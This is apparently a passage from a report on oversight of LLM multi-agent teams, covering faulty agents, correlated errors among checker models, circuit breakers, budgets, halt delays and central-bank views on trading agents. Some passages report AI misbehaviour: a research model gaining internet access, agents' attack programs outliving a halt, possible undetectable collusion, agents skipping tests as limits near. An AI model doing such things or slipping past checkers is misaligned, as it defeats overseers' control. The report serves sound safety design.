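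Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each team faulty and measured how much the team's score fell. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or inserted errors into its messages. The score fell by 23.7 points in chains, by 10.5 in flat teams whose members talk to each other as equals, and by 5.5 in hierarchies. This ranking was the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

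A hierarchy may stop errors because the agent at the top sees several versions of the same work and can reject a bad one. This requires at least two agents to do the same task. If each specialist does a different task and sends one report, the manager has no second version to compare it with.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Only two systems represent each structure, and one of the chains and one of the flat teams attempted only programming, the task on which faults did the most damage. In the hierarchies, the faulty agent was a debater or a solver, never the judge that combined their work. In two other systems, Huang and colleagues found that programming scores were 4 to 5 points lower when the fault was in the agent that gives instructions than when it was in the agent that carries them out.

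They also tried two additions to the weaker structures. The "Challenger" is an instruction to every agent to question what it receives, and the "Inspector" is an agent that reviews and corrects all messages. A faulty programmer lowered one programming chain's score from 76.2 to 43.3. The Challenger raised it to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4 and both together to 75.0. Without faults, the Challenger lowered the team's score by 1.6 points, or fewer than three of the 164 problems.

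Programming tasks may make such reviewers look more effective than they would be on other tasks, because code either works or fails. Even so, in all six systems, the other agents accepted wrong code when it carried a comment saying that someone had fixed the bug.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker that uses the same model as the agents may approve errors it would have made itself. In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as right when those answers matched their own.

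Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this weakens a panel of judges that choose the better of two answers. As with the trading agents, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

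These figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors different checkers would catch. Suppose an agent is wrong in 8 per cent of its judgments, and the checker approves an error whenever the checker is also wrong about that question.

| Checker | Wrong judgments it approves | Right judgments it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
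| Small open model, wrong 34% of the time, correlation 0.07 | 3.6% | 30% |

Shares of all judgments.

The correlated checker misses more than half of the errors. The much weaker open model catches slightly more of them because its mistakes are different, but it also wrongly rejects nearly a third of all judgments. Its rejections could be used to trigger a lookup, but they would be too unreliable to treat as final. Hossain and colleagues found something similar for voting. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, but on one of the two test sets the three leading models voted more accurately on their own.

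AgentAsk's results are consistent with this. When GPT-4o-mini asked the questions in teams that also ran on GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, compared with more than three when a specially trained small model asked them. The difference may come from the training as well as from the change of model.

Checkers do not always share errors to this extent. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether agents' work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16 per cent on research tasks and 21 per cent on programming tasks, partly because some models were stricter than others. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The overlap evidently depends on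 the task, so an operator would have to measure it on examples with known answers.

When only some verdicts can be checked, shared errors can also make checking close votes worse than checking at random. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the results for nine agents that are usually wrong 20 per cent of the time, but in a tenth of cases rely on the same flawed evidence. If that evidence makes each agent wrong 80 per cent of the time, checking close votes leaves 7.9 per cent of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1 per cent for the same number of random checks. If it makes each agent wrong 90 per cent of the time, checking close votes leaves 10.0 per cent wrong, compared with 9.4 per cent for random checks, because the misled agents are then nearly unanimous. Five-to-four votes occur in about 8 per cent of misled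 cases when the error rate is 80 per cent, but in under 1 per cent when it is 90. Choosing checks by how much error each should remove left 6.7 per cent wrong, but this requires knowing how the agents fail.

### When every message depends on one checker

The filter in *From Spark to Fire* gives all agents the same record of confirmed claims. If a false claim enters that record, the filter will protect the error by labelling a later correction red, because it contradicts a confirmed claim, and sending it back for rewriting. This follows from the filter's rules, but the experiments did not test it. The section on software teams describes a similar result for hubs, where a claim planted in the central agent reached every other agent.

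The record does make such an error easier to repair. It stores each claim's source and the claims that support it, so an operator who discovers the error can trace what the team based on it. The filter can also reconstruct this history from old logs.

According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), the software that coordinates coding agents typically confirms that each agent followed the procedure and reported that it had finished, but does not establish that the result is correct. This is dangerous when an organisation treats that confirmation as proof of correctness.

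### When the lone dissenter is right

Making agents more sceptical makes them less likely to accept true messages as well as false ones. Suppose one agent in a team of five finds a mistake and tells the other four. If each of the four accepts the correction with probability 0.37, the chance that at least one does so in the first round is 84 per cent. If general distrust lowers the probability to 0.10, that chance falls to 34 per cent.

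Correct agents are at a disadvantage when they are outnumbered. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups overrode a correct minority in 11.4 per cent of cases with three agents and 17.7 per cent with seven. The share of cases in which a group with a correct minority recovered from a wrong majority fell from 7.9 to 2.5 per cent. Such a recovery depends on agents voicing their disagreement, according to *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026).

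A single ally often makes it easier for a person to resist a wrong majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested this with models that each saw answers from seven peers. The smallest models conformed to the wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time with no ally, 29.2 per cent with one and 3.5 per cent with four. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1 per cent of the time with no ally, and less with each ally added. Adding one honest dissenter to a team of small models may therefore not reduce conformity.

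A lone correct agent fares better when claims are checked against evidence than when they are generally distrusted. Under its strict policy, the filter sends a new claim to every agent as confirmed if the knowledge base supports it, however many agents disagree. If the knowledge base has nothing on the subject, the filter sends the claim out with a warning.

When there is no evidence to consult, agents can weigh each sender's track record instead. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), agents see a trust score for each peer, based on how often it was right in earlier rounds, and follow the answer with the most total trust, not the most votes. One reliable agent can then outweigh several unreliable ones. But this method requires knowing which earlier answers were right, and the other agents will still disregard a usually unreliable agent when it alone has the decisive fact.

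## Circuit breakers, budgets and emergency halts

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or limits activity once a measured quantity, such as spending or the fall in a price, crosses a threshold. It works even if nobody yet knows what has gone wrong, whereas fact checks and trust scores work only if someone can find out which claims are true.

### Breakers in software and markets

Software circuit breakers are named after the switch that cuts off a building's electricity when too much current flows. The software version sits between a program and a service it calls, such as a payment system. It lets calls through when it is "closed", just as a closed electrical switch lets current through.

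1. While the breaker is closed, it passes calls on and counts failures.
2. When failures reach a limit, such as five in a row, the breaker opens. Further calls fail at once without reaching the service.
3. After a set time, such as a minute, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another minute.

With these settings, an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool can reach it about 65 times in an hour, compared with the 15,000 calls in the ledger incident described earlier. But the breaker has to count the broken tool's failures. A breaker on the paid service will never open if the broken tool is part of the agent's own software and the paid calls around it all succeed.

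US stock markets use one set of breakers for the whole market and another for single shares.

| Breaker | What it measures | What trips it | What stops | How activity resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Failed calls to one service | A set number or share of failures | One program's calls to that service | A trial call after a set time |
| Whole market, levels 1 and 2 | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | 7%, then 13% | All share trading | Auctions after 15 minutes |
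| Whole market, level 3 | The same | 20% | All share trading | The next trading day |
| Price band for one share | Distance from the share's average price over five minutes | 15 seconds at the edge of the band | Trading in that share | An auction after five minutes |

Falls of 7 and 13 per cent do not stop trading in the last 35 minutes of the day. Exchanges refuse any trade outside a band around a share's average price, which limits the price even before trading pauses. The band is usually 5 per cent on either side of the average for a large company's share and 10 per cent for most others. US regulators introduced the bands after the 2010 crash, when the pause in futures trading did not cover individual shares.

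The whole-market breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, each time after a 7 per cent fall. The S&P 500 closed lower still on three of those days, down 7.6, 9.5 and 12.0 per cent, and closed down 5.2 per cent on the fourth. A halt gives traders time to check the news and place new orders, but it does not change the news. In the loop equation, a pause by itself changes neither the gain nor the deviation, so the loop continues from where it stopped unless something else changes in the meantime.

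### Limits for a whole team

In a livelock, every call can succeed, so a breaker that only counts failures stays closed. A team of agents needs limits on more than failures, and the simplest is a budget for the whole job, in money, tokens or steps.

The software that enforces the budget must handle agents that spend at the same moment. Suppose $10 is left and five agents check the balance at the same time, each about to make an $8 call. All five find enough money, and the team spends $40. To prevent this, each agent has to reserve the cost before it makes the call, and the software returns whatever the call does not use. When an agent creates a helper, the helper's budget should come out of that agent's own budget. Otherwise a team could get more money by adding agents.

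A limit on message rates slows a loop but doesn't end it. At ten messages a minute, two agents that reply to every message still exchange 14,400 messages a day. Rate limits are more useful when speed causes the damage. In the earlier example of ten agents polling a queue, capping each agent at ten requests a minute leaves room for 90 jobs a minute, and no agent can gain by asking more often. Spreading out sales likewise prevented crashes in a smaller group of Wang and Saxena's trading agents, but not in a larger one.

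Internet routers use a different limit to keep data from circling forever. Each packet carries a number that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. Messages between agents could carry a similar number, with each reply's number set one lower than that of the message it answers. If the first message had carried the number 20, the relay between Ash and Flux would have ended after 20 messages, unless one of them began a new chain. Flux's scheduled job could have begun one, because a message triggered by a timer is not a reply. A budget for the whole task would still have counted that message.

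### A two-agent loop under such a rule

Software can also detect when a team of agents returns to an earlier state. After each turn, the software records the state of the shared work, such as files, settings and test results, and compares this record with earlier ones. It leaves out the time and the wording of messages because these nearly always differ.

Suppose this breaker opens when the same state appears for the third time. The executor and critic that kept changing a service's timeout would produce this record:

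| Turn | Agent | Timeout | Test run | Failed requests | Times seen | Breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executor | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 3 | 1 | Closed |
| 2 | Critic | 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 0 | 1 | Closed |
| 3 | Executor | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 3 | 2 | Closed |
| 4 | Critic | 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 0 | 2 | Closed |
| 5 | Executor | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 3 | 3 | Opens |

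The breaker trips after 15 steps, well before the 50-step limit considered earlier. It then stops both agents from changing the service but still lets them read its settings.

An ordinary software breaker would now wait a minute and try again, in case the broken service has recovered. Waiting does not resolve a conflict between two instructions, so something has to change in the half-open state. For example, the software could give one agent both instructions and a single trial turn. If that agent finds that 15 seconds satisfies both tests, the breaker closes. If it returns to 5 or 30 seconds, the breaker opens again and a person decides which instruction matters more.

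Exact comparison misses a loop if any recorded detail changes on every turn. The file in which Ash recorded the time of each check, for example, would never have matched an earlier version. Looser comparison, such as ignoring small differences, catches more loops but also flags legitimate work. A programmer agent may see the same test fail after five different repairs before the sixth one works.

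A growing loop may never return to an earlier state. The two Amazon sellers' prices, for example, were new every day. A limit on size would have worked better there, because a cap at twice the starting price would have stopped the rise after about three days. None of these rules does much about a false claim that spreads quickly and then persists. The notice that Xie and colleagues planted spread through a mesh in far too few messages to exceed a sensible budget.

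### The delay before a halt takes effect

A halt takes time to work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI built the system to contain its own research models, one of which had gained limited internet access in September, not to break loops between agents in ordinary use. The figure still gives an idea of how fast a large company can stop its own systems.

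An agent making 15,000 calls an hour will make about 146 more in the 35 seconds after the order to halt. At the ledger incident's average of roughly $3.30 a call, those calls would cost about $480. The delay before the order matters more, because an agent makes 2,500 calls in the ten minutes a person might take to notice the problem.

The same 35-second delay can be far more expensive elsewhere. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital kept sending orders because it did not detect that it had already filled them. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of this trading. That averages about $170,000 a second, or $6 million in 35 seconds.

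A growing loop adds more messages during the delay than a steady one. Among the three agents in a shared channel described earlier, the number of messages doubles each round. If a round takes five seconds, a 35-second delay allows seven more rounds. If the halt order comes after a round of 1,000 messages, those seven rounds produce 254,000 more, provided nothing else slows the agents down. A steady loop of 1,000 messages a round would produce only 7,000. If the order came at 100 messages a round instead, the growing loop would add 25,400, so an early automatic trigger can prevent more messages than a faster switch.

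The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's continuous monitoring of its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to that work's computing cost. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks to strengthen its own research systems and test them with attacks. It then kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller jobs tested the safeguards. This staged restart was a manual version of a circuit breaker's half-open state, with people deciding when the trial had succeeded.

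### The Bank of England's case

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could then amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their goals drift from their original ones or from the aims of public policy.

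Breeden argued that regulators should ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what many models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. The Bank is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden suggested that the same work could examine whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse. It could also test whether public policy goals can be built into agents' objectives.

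In her speech, Breeden raised halts as a question for research and proposed no thresholds. She considered it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes. That is an argument for making halts automatic, because a halt that waits for a person has the same weakness.

A breaker should probably not depend on finding a faulty model, either. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, returned to the subject in November and warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a headline about an investigation made hundreds of agents sell, and selling on bad news is not obviously a malfunction. The market's own breakers avoid this problem because they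 measure prices rather than the quality of anyone's decisions.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, has warned about trading agents for longer. In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, he worried that agents could learn to collude in ways that people would struggle to detect, or to seek out market instability (Kitco, 2024). He proposed testing models extensively against each other before use and making them follow the spirit of regulations as well as the letter. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank did not yet see a systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

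The Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists his latest speech on the subject, "Principals and Agents", under 11 November 2026. According to Jakubowski's (2026) summary, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, he warns that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, which is the readiness of other traders to buy or sell without a large change in price.

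A trading halt helps mainly by giving buyers time to come back, as they did in 2010. If the usual buyers are agents that all withdrew for the same reason, they may still be absent when trading reopens, and the halt could slow the crash without reducing how far the price falls.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, went further than asking for research and in September called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026). Unlike an ordinary circuit breaker, a kill switch needs someone with the authority to use it and has no built-in rule for restarting.

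The committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited for now. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80 per cent of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions under human control. Forty-six per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms, so they do not show how much money the agents control.

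### Rushing to act before the halt

A trader who expects a circuit breaker to halt trading soon has a reason to sell now. Those sales push prices closer to the threshold that triggers the halt, which gives other traders the same reason to sell. The breaker can therefore create its own feedback loop, which economists call the magnet effect.

The best-known example is from China, where a rule introduced in January 2016 paused share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 per cent. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached both limits, the second within minutes of trading resuming. The same thing happened on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour in total. Regulators then suspended the rule. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so a trader still holding shares after the pause had little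 time to sell.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues show how this can happen in a mathematical model of rational traders. In the model, as the price nears the threshold, it becomes more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without a breaker. But a working group of US exchanges and trading firms reviewed the March 2020 halts and found no significant magnet effect. The US levels are also further apart, with six percentage points between the first and second. The Chinese failure is therefore good evidence against closely spaced limits but weaker evidence against market halts in general.

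Language model agents might react similarly to a limit. In Payne's wargame, GPT-5.2 used far more force in scenarios with a deadline, and a budget that is about to run out resembles a deadline. An agent that can see it has only a few steps left may skip tests or push through a risky change. Hiding the limit would remove this incentive, but the agent would then have no chance to finish or hand over its work in an orderly way.

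### False alarms and unfinished work

When loops are rare, even a circuit breaker that seldom stops a healthy job can stop more healthy jobs than looping ones. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent jobs a day and ten get stuck in a loop. A budget limit stops all ten, but also stops 1 per cent of the ordinary jobs, which are just unusually long. Only about 9 per cent of the roughly 110 jobs it stops each day are really looping. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may soon start approving every request for more budget.

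Raising the limit reduces false alarms but lets real loops run longer. Using stages, as the US stock market does, can also reduce the harm from a mistake. The software could slow the agents down at a low threshold, stop them from changing anything at a higher one, and end the job only at the highest.

Separate halts can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 US shares and funds, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so traders found it hard to price funds while some of those shares were not trading. Similarly, if a breaker stops only the agent that updates inventory records, a purchasing agent that relies on those records will order from outdated figures.

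An abrupt stop can leave work half done. An agent moving a client's savings from one fund to another may have sold the first but not yet bought the second, which leaves the client in cash while prices move. An agent that pays an invoice but stops before recording it may pay again when it resumes. Developers have to build in protections before a halt happens. The standard ones are to group steps so that either all or none take effect, or to give each payment a unique number so that the bank rejects a repeat.

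Stopping the model also does not stop everything it has started. For example, the attack programs that agents wrote in Anthropic's conflict experiment could keep running after the agents were stopped. Orders already sent to an exchange remain valid unless someone cancels them. A complete halt therefore has to stop running programs, cancel scheduled jobs and pending orders, and revoke the agents' passwords and access keys.

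People under pressure can make matters worse if they have no prepared way to stop a system. Knight's staff suspected the new version of their software and removed it from seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then ran the old version and began making the same mistake as the one faulty server. With a switch that blocked all of the firm's orders, the staff could have stopped the faulty orders without first finding the cause.

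### Loops between companies

A company's budget covers only its own agents' spending, so a loop between two companies may look half as large to each of them. Either company can still break a simple loop alone. If one of the two Amazon sellers had capped its price, the other's would have stopped rising too. But each seller saw only its rival's price rising and had no reason to suspect that its own program was the cause.

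When hundreds of firms run interacting agents, stopping one firm's agents changes little. A share exchange can halt all of its traders because every order passes through it, but no single system handles all the actions of agents that send emails, book freight or move deposits between banks. A shared switch would also add a risk, because a fault or an attacker could stop every firm at once. Breeden mentions a comparable risk in cyber defence, where a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted businesses in 2024.

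Halting only AI agents would first require identifying them. Business Quarter notes that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Some institutions already restrict outside agents' automated access to customers' accounts, which gives each institution a way to block those agents from its own systems.

Firms could also detect a common rush to sell without revealing their orders to each other. Suppose three firms are selling shares worth £40 million, £70 million and £20 million. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

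| Firm | True sales | Random numbers | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +300 − 500 | −160 |
| B | 70 | −300 + 150 | −80 |
| C | 20 | −150 + 500 | 370 |
| Total | 130 | 0 | 130 |

The reported figures are meaningless on their own, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. A coordinator can therefore trip a breaker when the total reaches £100 million, without learning what any firm sold. The method fails if a firm drops out halfway or reports a false figure, and any two firms could combine what they know to work out the third's sales.

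Even after a rush to sell is detected, each firm would have to halt its own agents, and a firm that kept selling while the others waited could get a better price. An exchange can prevent this by refusing that firm's orders. Outside an exchange, the firms would need a contract or a regulator to make them all stop.
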